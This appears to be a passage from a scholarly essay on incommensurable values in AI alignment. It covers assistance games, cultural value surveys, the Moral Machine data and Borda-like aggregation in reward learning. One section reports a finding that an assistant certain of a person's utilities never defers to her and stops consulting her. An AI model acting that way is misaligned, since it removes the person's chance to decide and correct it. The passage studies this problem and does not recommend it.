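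Wang doubts that most annotators, if asked whether they find two options incommensurable, could reliably distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty, and he thinks that data from a few trained experts would be unrepresentative. The questions in the table avoid the technical vocabulary, but they require several answers for every pair. The company cannot get the information from the finished model either. A probability of about 50% for each option may reflect uncertainty or a rating of the two as equally good, so Wang rejects equal probabilities as a test for hard choices.

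### When a hard choice looks like a mistake

Random-looking answers also affect whether an assistant should let people decide for themselves. Benavoli and colleagues study this in an assistance game, a model in which an assistant aims only to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her comparisons. The person has a plan, and the assistant finds an alternative. It can carry out the alternative at once, leave her plan alone, or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off and keeps her plan.

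Benavoli and colleagues first assume that the person has a single utility function and reports her preferences honestly, and that communication uses no resources. If she always picks the option that is better for her, the assistant never loses by deferring to her, and it can gain if it is unsure what she wants. If she sometimes picks the worse option by mistake and the assistant is already certain of her utilities, deferring is never its best choice.

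When she makes mistakes and the assistant is also uncertain, whether it should defer to her depends on how often she picks correctly and how much the options are worth. Suppose her plan is worth 6, and the assistant thinks the alternative is equally likely to be worth 5.5 or 7.5. Choosing the alternative without asking her is worth 6.5 on average. If she always picks correctly, deferring is worth 6.75, because she accepts the alternative when it is worth 7.5 and otherwise keeps her plan. The two approaches are equally good if she picks correctly 75% of the time. At 62%, deferring is worth only 6.37, so the assistant does better to act without asking.

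Benavoli and colleagues then give the person two utility functions. They call options incomparable when neither function settles the choice between them. When she has to choose between such options, she weighs the two values, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. In the careers example, law scores 10 for money and 2 for art, improved law scores 11 and 2, and music scores 2 and 10. Suppose the weight on money averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

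The chooser then picks law over music whenever the weight on money exceeds 0.5, which happens half the time. She picks improved law over music whenever the weight exceeds 8/17 (about 0.47), which happens about 62% of the time. She always picks improved law over law, because the raise counts in its favour whatever the weight.

At the average weight, improved law scores 0.5 more than both music and law. An assistant built on a single utility function would therefore treat her choices as always correct between improved law and law, but wrong 38% of the time between improved law and music, even though the difference in score is the same. Benavoli and colleagues show that, if the weight does not vary too much, forced choices between incomparable options make a fully rational person look like someone with one utility function who makes errors. The apparent errors become more frequent as the conflict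 between her two values grows.

She has made no mistakes, because each time she picked the better option by the weight she was using. But an assistant that is certain of her average utilities will treat the variation in her choices as error and never defer to her. It will stop asking her about the choices she might want to think over herself.

The problem goes away if she can answer that the options are incomparable and the assistant keeps a separate utility for each of her values. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning no other action is better for her overall. With a single utility function, deferring was always best for an uncertain assistant. This result is weaker because the assistant may now have several undominated actions and no way to choose among them. It also does not protect people who make mistakes, since an assistant that is certain of their utilities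 still has no reason to defer to them.

An assistant that tracks its uncertainty may defer to the person even if it learned from forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the single-utility game, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while assistants that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did. If sending messages carries any penalty, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

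Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current procedure for aligning language models is "flawed from the start", because annotators usually have to state a preference. This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which is about an assistant deciding whether to consult someone. Reward-model training by itself doesn't involve that decision. The theorem matters more for agents that act for a user and must judge when to check with her.

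### Wang's three alignment problems

Wang argues that agents that cannot recognise hard choices create three problems, which he calls unreliability, blockage and untrustworthiness. Unreliability means that an agent trained on choice data cannot reliably learn a person's values, because those data cannot show what she prefers when she has no preference.

Blockage arises when developers try to specify the values directly. Wang's example is the allocation of livers from deceased donors. Sharing organs across a wider area gives sicker patients a better chance, but it also means longer transport and a higher risk of organ damage. Researchers have simulated a rule that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule ranks every patient.

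If all experts on medical ethics agreed, with complete certainty, that a range of penalties is acceptable and none is uniquely correct, a rule with one penalty could not express this agreement. Wang thinks any pluralist set of values will run into this problem, whereas pure utilitarianism and strict priority rules may avoid it. A list of Pareto-optimal options would not solve it, because the list can include options that anyone could rank. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on it, since the cake is better in one respect.

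Blockage is less serious if the hospital only needs an acceptable rule. It can choose a penalty from the middle of the range and make no allocation that the experts would call wrong. Applying the same penalty to everyone also helps it treat patients alike. The rule becomes a problem when a doctor tells a family that another patient had the stronger claim, and the only basis for this is the penalty the hospital happened to choose.

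The problem of untrustworthiness is that people may distrust an agent that never hesitates. If Sartre's student had chosen between his mother and the war without difficulty, people would have thought something was wrong with him. Wang expects them to distrust a machine for the same reason. This is the weakest of the three problems, because it rests on an intuition about a person, and people may not expect a machine to hesitate.

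Wang notes that people have long let ordinary computer programs choose for them without requiring the programs to recognise hard choices. He thinks the issue is more pressing for AI agents because they have more general tasks and less supervision. But he does not want agents to stop at every hard choice. A self-driving car that handed each one to the driver would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents.

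### Preferences as the target

Tan and colleagues make the more basic objection that preferences would be the wrong target even if developers could record them perfectly, because people construct preferences from their values and reasons.

One proposed model divides a decision into three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Someone choosing between careers first evaluates each for money and for art. She then tries to weigh money against art, which may produce a ranking or leave the careers unranked. Finally she chooses one, which she can do even if they are unranked. The company collecting her comparisons sees only this choice, and a standard reward model treats it as a noisy report of a complete ranking from the second stage.

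The comparison data don't include the reasons from the first stage. One annotator may recommend law for the salary and another for the intellectual challenge. Their clicks look the same, but if the salary fell, the first would probably change her recommendation and the second might not. A learner that has only the clicks has little basis for predicting this difference.

Tan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. For general assistants, they propose norms suited to the assistant's role. Wang replies that these norms can conflict and lead to hard choices of their own. He also defends preference data as plentiful and more democratic than methods that rely on experts. He criticises Tan and colleagues for treating incommensurability as bounded rationality. This seems unfair, since they discuss it separately,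 as a limitation of utility functions and not of people.

### When approximate scores are good enough

A developer can accept most of this and still use a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* values it for simplifying training but acknowledges that fatigue, ambiguous tasks and disagreement about values also affect the labels. Tan and colleagues themselves say that reward functions are useful partly because they are compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would take an enormous amount of space and give little guidance on a new choice.

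The developer's reply is convincing when most comparisons have a clear answer and the system needs only one acceptable output. If a user asks for a short summary of a report, many summaries will do, so it hardly matters if training has created a slight preference between two good ones. Discarding undecided answers may also be harmless if the only aim is to predict winners. Tang and colleagues got small gains by ignoring draws, which supports this.

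Good results on standard tests are weaker evidence for the reply than they seem. If undecided pairs are removed from a test, as they were from the two HelpSteer datasets for training, the test cannot penalise a model for inventing a preference on them. The forum post on covering considerations concedes that methods which combine separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness do well on existing tasks, but predicts that they will generalise badly to trade-offs their designers did not foresee.

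The reply fails when someone treats the score gap as a measure of how much better one option is, or when an agent uses it to decide whether to consult the user. It also fails when one system makes the same hard choice for many people. A chooser who picks a career at random affects only her own life, but the careers assistant, trained on her answers with β at 5, would recommend improved law over music to about 96% of clients facing that choice, even if all of them were as torn as she was. If the company had asked her about the two legal jobs only a tenth as often as about the other pairs, the figure would have been about 68%.

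## How values differ between cultures, and what the data show

The careers assistant would probably have clients in many countries, and some of them would weigh a job against duties to parents or neighbours rather than against art. People often call the values of different cultures incommensurable. They may mean that the cultures weigh the same values differently, that they settle the same hard choice by different customs, that one has a concept the other lacks, or that some people refuse to trade a sacred value for money. Most of these differences can exist even when everyone involved can rank every option.

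### Different weights on the same values

Suppose a woman is offered a good job abroad, but her ageing parents hope she will stay nearby. The job scores 9 for career and 3 for family, and staying scores 4 for career and 8 for family. If family gets a weight of w and career a weight of 1 − w, the job is worth 9 − 6w and staying is worth 4 + 4w, so the two tie when w is 0.5.

| Weights on family in culture A | Weights on family in culture B | Result |
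|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | A ranks the job first and B ranks staying first |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Neither culture ranks the options |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | A ranks the job first and B does not rank the options |

With weights of exactly 0.3 and 0.7, people in both cultures have a complete ranking. The job scores 7.2 against 5.2 in culture A and 4.8 against 6.8 in culture B, so the cultures disagree even though the options are commensurable in both. If both cultures accept any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, they agree that neither option is better. Cultures can also disagree about whether a choice is hard, as in the last row.

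Sartre's student faced a choice that people in very different places have recognised as hard. His problem is close to the one in an old Chinese saying, that nobody can be both fully loyal to the state and fully devoted to their parents.

### Customs that settle a hard choice

A community may have a custom for choosing between two options even when neither is better. In one place the youngest daughter stays with her parents, and in another grown children leave and send money home. The options are incommensurable in both places, and the cultures differ only in how they settle the choice. A developer who counted choices would find nearly everyone staying in one country and leaving in the other, and would fit a large gap between the two options' scores in each.

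The developer could look for the difference by asking whether someone who broke the custom had made a worse choice or only an unusual one. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports relevant data from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who each answered once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. A person who reports a firm expectation in her community and no preference of her own may be describing a custom that settles a hard choice.

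Customs can also change what the options involve. If the daughter's parents and their neighbours have always assumed that she would stay, her leaving will hurt her parents more than it would hurt parents elsewhere. Staying may then really be better for her, even though the same choice would be hard in a place without that custom.

### Concepts without a close counterpart

The Chinese word *xiao*, usually translated as "filial piety", covers caring for one's parents, respecting and obeying them, and honouring them after their death. English has no everyday word for all of this, but people who use the concept can rank options with it. For example, visiting a sick father is more filial than ignoring him. An outsider can learn to make the same comparisons.

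Ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, is harder to translate. Speakers often explain it by saying that a person is a person through other people. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 called for ubuntu instead of victimisation, and in 1995 judges of the Constitutional Court appealed to ubuntu when they abolished the death penalty. They used it to rank one way of treating criminals above another, and readers in other countries can follow their reasoning whether or not they accept it.

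"More filial" and "closer to ubuntu" are covering considerations, respects in which people can compare things. Someone who lacks one of these concepts cannot make the comparison, but she can overcome that ignorance by learning the concept. Incommensurability may appear once she understands filial piety and asks how it weighs against personal freedom. That question can be just as hard for someone who grew up with the concept.

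Learning from comparisons is still a problem when the instructions omit a concept that matters to annotators. If the instructions ask which reply is "more helpful", an annotator who cares about filial piety has to treat it as part of helpfulness or ignore it, and the recorded choice doesn't show which they did.

### Pluralism without relativism

Isaiah Berlin denied that his pluralism about values was relativism. In his 1988 essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he compared relativism to a difference in taste, where one person prefers coffee, another prefers champagne, and there is nothing more to discuss. He described pluralism as the view that people can pursue many different ends and still be rational and able to understand one another. Modern readers can learn from Plato or the novels of medieval Japan, for example, without living by the same values.

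Berlin thought there were limits to what counts as a human value. He imagined people who worshipped trees only because they were made of wood and who could give no other explanation, and said he would not know what they meant. If they worshipped the trees as symbols of fertility, he could understand them without sharing their religion.

Pluralists and relativists explain hard choices differently. Pluralists often compare the life of a nun with that of a mother, since nobody can fully live both and no common measure seems to rank them. If neither life is better, a culture that ranks every nun above every mother is mistaken, and so is a culture with the opposite ranking. A relativist would say each ranking is correct in its own culture, which leaves no hard choice in either.

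Pluralists can criticise another culture without a common measure of value, because they claim only that some pairs of options have no ranking. They can still hold that a life of torture is worse than either the nun's or the mother's, because it is worse on any reasonable weighting of the values involved. So a developer who finds that two cultures disagree does not yet know whether both answers are acceptable or one of them is wrong.

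### Rival traditions and their standards

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that each side in debates about war, abortion and medical care reasons validly from its own premises, but the premises come from different traditions and there is no agreed way to weigh them. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he added that the standards for judging an argument also belong to particular traditions.

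This incommensurability is between standards, rather than between two options. A Confucian might judge the woman's choice by what a daughter owes her parents, and a utilitarian by the total welfare it produces. Each may decide without hesitation whether taking the job or staying is better. But they share no standard for deciding who is right, so their conflict is a disagreement in the defined sense.

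Critics reply that people do learn other traditions, criticise them, and use what they have learned to criticise their own. Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that we could not even identify a disagreement with people whose beliefs were completely untranslatable, because we have to share many beliefs with them to see where we differ. MacIntyre accepted much of this. He thought a person could learn a second tradition from the inside, as a child learns a first language. He also thought a tradition could fail by its own standards, and that its followers could then find that a rival explained the failure better than they could. His main example was Thomas Aquinas, who brought together the rival traditions of Aristotle and Augustine.

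The reply refutes the claim that cultures are sealed off from each other, but learning another tradition does not guarantee that a person can tell which option is better. A woman who knows both Confucian and liberal ethics well may understand the case for the job and the case for her parents, and still find neither option better. She would then face an ordinary hard choice between values from two traditions.

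### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Psychologists call a value sacred when people treat it as something that must never be traded for ordinary goods such as money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such a trade a taboo trade-off. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another.

In an experiment that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, American participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In another, he had one liver for two dying boys. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. Participants thought better of him for taking a long time to choose between the two boys, but worse of him for taking a long time to choose between a boy and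 money, even if he chose the boy.

These results give some support to Wang's idea that people distrust an agent who never hesitates, at least when the agent is human and the choice is tragic. But participants judged Robert rather than reporting their own ranking. They may have wanted him to hesitate because the boys' claims were incommensurable, because the claims were exactly equal, or because he might have missed a relevant fact, and the questions could not distinguish between these reasons.

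People can refuse a trade either because they always put one value first or because they refuse to compare the options at all. Refusing to trade a boy for money is usually closer to the first attitude, which Griffin called trumping and which still allows a complete ranking of the options. Raz's married people, who refuse to spend a month apart for money, show the second.

In a 2007 paper, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues studied sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They described hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Some deals only required people to give up something, such as land or the right of return. Others added a material benefit or a symbolic concession in which the other side gave up something sacred of its own. The researchers then measured participants' anger and support for violence.

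Among people who believed that no benefit could ever justify the compromise, the material benefit strengthened opposition and the symbolic concession weakened it. About 46% of the settlers believed this about giving up land, so even people in the same settlements disagreed over whether the land was sacred.

The design resembles the small-improvement test, because the researchers held a deal fixed and added money to it. Someone who found the deal and its rejection incommensurable would see the money as an improvement and remain undecided. These respondents treated it as an insult, so the money made the deal worse for them. This suggests a firm ranking against the deal, although the anger may have been directed at whoever proposed the money. The question of whether any benefit could justify the concession can identify trumping, but it has no answer for someone who cannot rank the two.

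### Value surveys and the spread within countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used cross-national surveys of values. His theory distinguishes ten basic values, including self-direction, conformity, security and benevolence. In one questionnaire, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. In another, they read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each one is to themselves.

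In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average ratings of values from broadly representative samples in 13 countries, from schoolteachers in 56 and from students in 54. The values ranked in much the same order almost everywhere. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, were near the top, and power, tradition and stimulation were near the bottom. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) later found that, for most values, people within a country differ from one another far more than countries do.

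Yao and colleagues used one of Schwartz's questionnaires with at least 150 people from each of four cultures. They compared averages between cultures and between groups within each culture, such as younger and older people or people from different regions. The typical difference was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between groups within a culture. These differences between averages leave out the variation between individuals within each group, which is probably larger. All four cultures are Asian, and three of them share a Confucian history, so the differences between cultures might be larger in a more varied set.

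General ratings of values also predict particular judgements poorly. Yao and colleagues had the same people choose and rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The order of two values in a person's questionnaire matched their order in a concrete situation about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The order also changed with the topic. Conformity received more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 versus 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 versus 0.361).

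A developer therefore cannot use a survey to determine how much weight family should have against career in the woman's decision. The pattern fits Richardson's weak commensurability, in which particular conflicts have answers even though the values have no general rate of exchange. It is not evidence for a stronger form of incommensurability, since the people in the study ranked the values each time.

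Rating scales cannot detect incommensurability. A respondent who rates both security and self-direction 5 out of 6 may find them equally important, may be unable to rank them, or may see a difference too small for the scale to record. The scale also concerns values in the abstract, whereas incommensurability, as defined here, is a relation between options.

### The Moral Machine

A much larger body of data concerns choices between outcomes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected on a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes failed. Each dilemma had two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing three passengers, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred.

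The dilemmas varied nine features at once, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much it changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over the other features. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so when a dilemma set young against old, visitors saved the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

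To compare cultures, Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

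The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. Across 72 countries, the more a country differed culturally from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its preferences in the game tended to differ from those in the United States, with a correlation of 0.49.

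These clusters differ in how much weight they give to the same considerations. The comparison uses standardised scores, which measure each country's preference relative to the average country's, so a low score for saving the young does not necessarily mean a preference for saving the old. The samples were also self-selected and probably lean towards people with internet access and an interest in driverless cars.

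To study variation within populations, Awad and colleagues used answers from 492,921 visitors about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits had a sizeable effect, and none split people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both favoured saving women, for example, though women did so more strongly. But small differences between groups do not show that individuals agree. The quarter of choices that went against the young may have come from people who disagreed with the majority, from other features of the dilemma, or from people who had no ranking and had to choose anyway.

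Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people experience inner conflict as well as disagreement with others and between cultures, but their format could not separate these. Visitors could not say that neither outcome was better. The website drew most dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice, and the researchers could not check whether a person's answer to the same dilemma varied.

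### Adding a third answer

Forced-choice questions can also hide a person's view that a feature should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. One version forced them to say, for instance, whether cars should save men or women. The other added the option of treating both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, while 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

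Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had favored equal treatment, because it was the only one of the three options that did not mention killing. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a further study, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. For gender, 92.6% still chose equal treatment, but 53.1% wanted to save people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

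The reply also included unpublished data from the original website, where 585,531 visitors had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should count. The middle position meant that the feature should not count either way. Visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common position was the middle. Only social status clearly conflicted with the earlier results, since people had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to the middle.

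A respondent who answers "treat equally" does not necessarily think the options are incommensurable. They may think that the deaths of a man and a woman are equally bad, that a car should not distinguish between men and women, or that the two deaths cannot be ranked. Paulo and Bigman point out that "equal" treatment can be understood in different ways, and propose the concept of impartiality instead.

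The small-improvement test would help to separate these meanings. If a man's life and a woman's life are exactly equal in value, saving two women should be better than saving one man, but if the lives are incommensurable, it might not be. In Bigman and Gray's main survey, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people over fewer. That exception fits the view that the lives are equal. But respondents answered the questions about number and gender separately, so nobody knows how they would have judged a choice between two women and one man.

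Later work on language models has kept the two-answer format. MultiTP, a benchmark that extends the Moral Machine to 107 languages, measures how closely models match each country's average preferences. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use MultiTP in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* to test a way of adapting a model to particular countries. They observe that values within a country vary with age and social position. The benchmark's target is still one set of averages per country, so a model could match it perfectly without representing disagreement within a country or the difficulty of a choice.

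### Opinions about and answers from language models

Researchers who study language models have also used existing opinion surveys. GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2023, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. It records the share of people in each surveyed country who chose each answer. The researchers compared these shares with the probabilities a model assigned to the same answers. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

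Keeping the whole distribution of a country's answers preserves the spread within the country, which an average loses. But each person gives only one answer, so if half of a country thinks a practice is acceptable and half thinks it is not, the figures do not show whether anyone is torn between the two views. Even a "don't know" answer would mix people who cannot rank two options with people who have never thought about them.

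PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, contains about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants rated replies from several models on a scale from 1 to 100 and gave written feedback. The dataset links each rating to the person who gave it, so researchers can compare people within a country as well as between countries. As with Schwartz's questionnaires, two equal ratings may mean indifference or incommensurability.

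The ratings also reflect qualities of a reply other than its values. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects and used a language model to classify the reasons in people's feedback. People cited agreement with the reply's values in only 11.4% of the feedback, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. The share citing values was only 10.4% even in the quarter of reply pairs whose values differed most, compared with 15.5% in a quarter where they differed much less. People may not always write down their real reasons, but a country's average ratings in PRISM are clearly a poor measure of its values.

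Community Alignment (2025) is a large recent dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons, in which annotators picked the reply they preferred. For the same project, researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models did. The dataset gives good evidence of variety between people, but annotators had to pick one even when they could not rank the replies.

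Yao and colleagues' own dataset comes closest to recording hard choices. For more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations, participants chose the relevant values, ranked them and wrote a reply in their own words. They could write that neither course of action was better, which they could not express by clicking on an answer. The written replies also show differences that the answers alone don't. For example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first was concerned with accuracy and the second with public order.

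Requiring participants to rank their values is still a problem. When a language model compared the written replies with the rankings, it judged that about 95% of the replies fitted the chosen values, but only about 35% clearly followed the participant's ranking. Some of these participants may have had no real order among their values and given one because the form required it. A simpler explanation is that a short reply seldom reveals an exact order.

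Participants answered a question only if they rated it at least 4 for cultural importance, for realism and for how differently their culture would judge it. This is a sensible way to find revealing situations, but it makes the answers unreliable evidence of how much cultures differ in general.

Two other recent datasets reduce judgements to a single label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, sort public issues in 14 languages into "consensus" and "pluralism", depending on whether people accept a common standard. They use "pluralism" to mean that conclusions vary with people's beliefs, so it is a label for disagreement. Each answer to a question is then labelled appropriate or inappropriate. They also report agreement below 70% between some pairs of countries, such as Germany and Russia, but these judgements came from a language model playing ten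 national characters. Yao and colleagues found that such simulations vary less than real people do, so the figures are not evidence about how Germans and Russians differ.

UniMoral has the advantage that people gave their moral judgements in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, without translation. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models against UniMoral's majority judgements and found that the models matched the English majority far better than the Hindi one. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people agreed with it, so it does not show how much people within each language group disagreed or whether individuals found the choice hard.

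### Questions that could detect a hard choice

None of these formats collects all the answers a researcher would need to find incommensurable options in several cultures. A suitable study could present two concrete options, as the Moral Machine does, and let people answer "equally good" or "neither is better, and they are not equal". As with the careers assistant's annotators, the researcher would also repeat the question later and ask a version with one option slightly improved. Asking what the community expects would help to identify customs.

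If 150 people in each of four countries answered four questions about each of ten pairs of options, the study would need 24,000 answers. That is far fewer than the number of comparisons in Community Alignment, so size is not the main difficulty.

Finding an addition that improves the option in every country is harder. A small payment makes the job abroad better for most people, but Ginges and Atran's respondents were angrier when a deal included money. If parents in one country would see a payment as buying their daughter, adding it would make the job worse there, and her refusal would look like a firm preference for staying. The researcher would first have to check that people in each country see the addition as an improvement, and choose a different addition where they do not.

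## Combining the preferences of different cultural groups

Suppose the woman with the job offer abroad has a seriously ill father. She can stay and look after him, go abroad, or agree with her employer to spend half of each year at home. The company behind the careers assistant wants one policy for such cases, so it consults two cultural groups of equal size. Everyone can rank all three options, and the members of each group agree with one another. The company still can't add up their preferences, because the two groups have no common unit of value.

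The company measures each group's preferences with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and gets the scores in the first two rows.

| | Stay | Compromise | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Sum with group 2's scores doubled | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Sum with group 2's scores halved | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The compromise wins on the original scores, going wins if the company doubles group 2's scores, and staying wins if it halves them. Rescaling the scores doesn't change anyone's preferences. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so scores of 0, 12 and 20 represent the same preferences as 0, 6 and 10.

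If one unit for group 2 counts as much as k units for group 1, staying scores 10, the compromise scores 6 + 6k and going scores 10k. The compromise wins when k is between 2/3 and 3/2. To choose k, the company has to make an interpersonal comparison by judging how much the decision matters to one group compared with the other. This problem is separate from incommensurability, since every person here can rank every option. If some of them could not, the company would have both problems.

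One solution is to score each group's options on the same range, from 0 for its worst to 10 for its best, as in the table. This assumes that the choice matters equally to both groups, but group 2 might be fairly content with any of the options. The scores also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the company adds the option of going abroad and breaking off contact with the father. Group 2 finds this exactly as bad as staying. Group 1 finds it far worse than going, so it scores the new option 0 and its scores for the original options become 10, 8 and 5. The totals are then 10 for staying, 14 for the compromise and 15 for going, so going wins because of an added option that neither group wants.

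The company could also multiply the scores, a rule called Nash welfare, which Halpern and colleagues give as an example of a more egalitarian rule than a sum. A reply worth 2 to everyone beats one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half, although the sums are equal. In the father's case the products are 0, 36 and 0, so the compromise wins, and it still wins if the company doubles or halves group 2's scores. But the products depend on where each scale has its zero, which is as arbitrary as the unit. Adding 10 to each of group 2's scores would make the products 100, 96 and 0, and staying would win.

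### Pooled training as a vote

In practice, the company would probably collect comparisons between replies, pool them and fit a single score per reply with the Bradley–Terry formula, rather than measure anyone's utilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure ranks replies by their Borda score. The score comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. In training, a reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

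The theorem assumes unlimited answers, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. With the best-fitting scores, the formula correctly predicts the share of contests that each reply wins, as in the example of the chooser's three careers. Raising a reply's score while the other scores stay fixed raises its predicted share, so a reply that wins a larger share of its contests has a higher score.

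Ernst Zermelo had the equation behind the proof in 1929, and Halpern and colleagues trace the theorem, in nearly its present form, to a 2009 paper. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with annotators as the voters.

In the father's case, the two groups rank the three replies in opposite orders, so every comparison splits evenly. All three replies have a Borda score of 50% and get the same reward. Both groups score the compromise closer to their favorite reply than to their least favorite, but the comparisons don't show this.

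The result changes if there is a fourth reply. Suppose it recommends taking the father abroad, both groups rank it third, and group 1 now supplies 55% of the annotators.

| Reply | Rank in group 1 (55%) | Rank in group 2 (45%) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 4 | 55% |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Take the father abroad | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Go | 4 | 1 | 45% |

A majority prefers staying to every other reply, but the reward model ranks the compromise first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A reply does well if most people prefer it to most alternatives, even if few love it. A company advising people of many backgrounds may want this, but critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

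Small decisions about the data can reverse the result. Many developers reduce the answers on each pair to a majority verdict before training. Staying then comes first, because it wins all three of its contests. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each reply wins.

The result also depends on how many drafts recommend the same thing. With the three original replies and two groups of equal size, all three replies tied. Suppose the language model adds a second draft that recommends staying, and everyone finds it slightly clumsier than the first. The first draft beats the clumsy one every time and splits its other contests evenly, so its Borda score rises to 67%, while the compromise and going remain at 50%. Staying wins because the model happened to write the same advice twice. Halpern and colleagues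 report a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the developers then have to decide which replies count as close.

Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In the example with four replies, if members of group 1 pretended to prefer taking the father abroad over the compromise, the compromise would drop from 67% to 48%, and staying would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about.

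The theorem describes an ideal case, and a real reward model may do worse than a Borda count. The reward model scores all replies with the same parameters, so adjusting one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a simple model of this kind, unlike a Borda count, can rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly worry that pooled comparisons ignore how much people care. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

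Suppose 80% of the students are wealthy. Reading about the grant is a nuisance worth −1 to each of them, but it is worth 10 to each of the other students. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But in 80% of comparisons, students will prefer the reply that doesn't mention it.

More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons alone, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical answers. They also found that if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, the trained scores do rank the options by average utility, under mild conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this requirement, because one reply matters enormously to a few students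 and the other doesn't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that benefits to different students can be averaged, which requires 10 for one student and −1 for another to be on the same scale. That is plausible for the grant, since few people would deny that paying for college matters more than reading an irrelevant paragraph. It is much less clear whose loss is greater when one group thinks a daughter is abandoning her father and the other thinks she is giving up her own life. They also recognise the danger that a system that gave full weight to strong preferences could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme views.

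### Groups that find the choice hard

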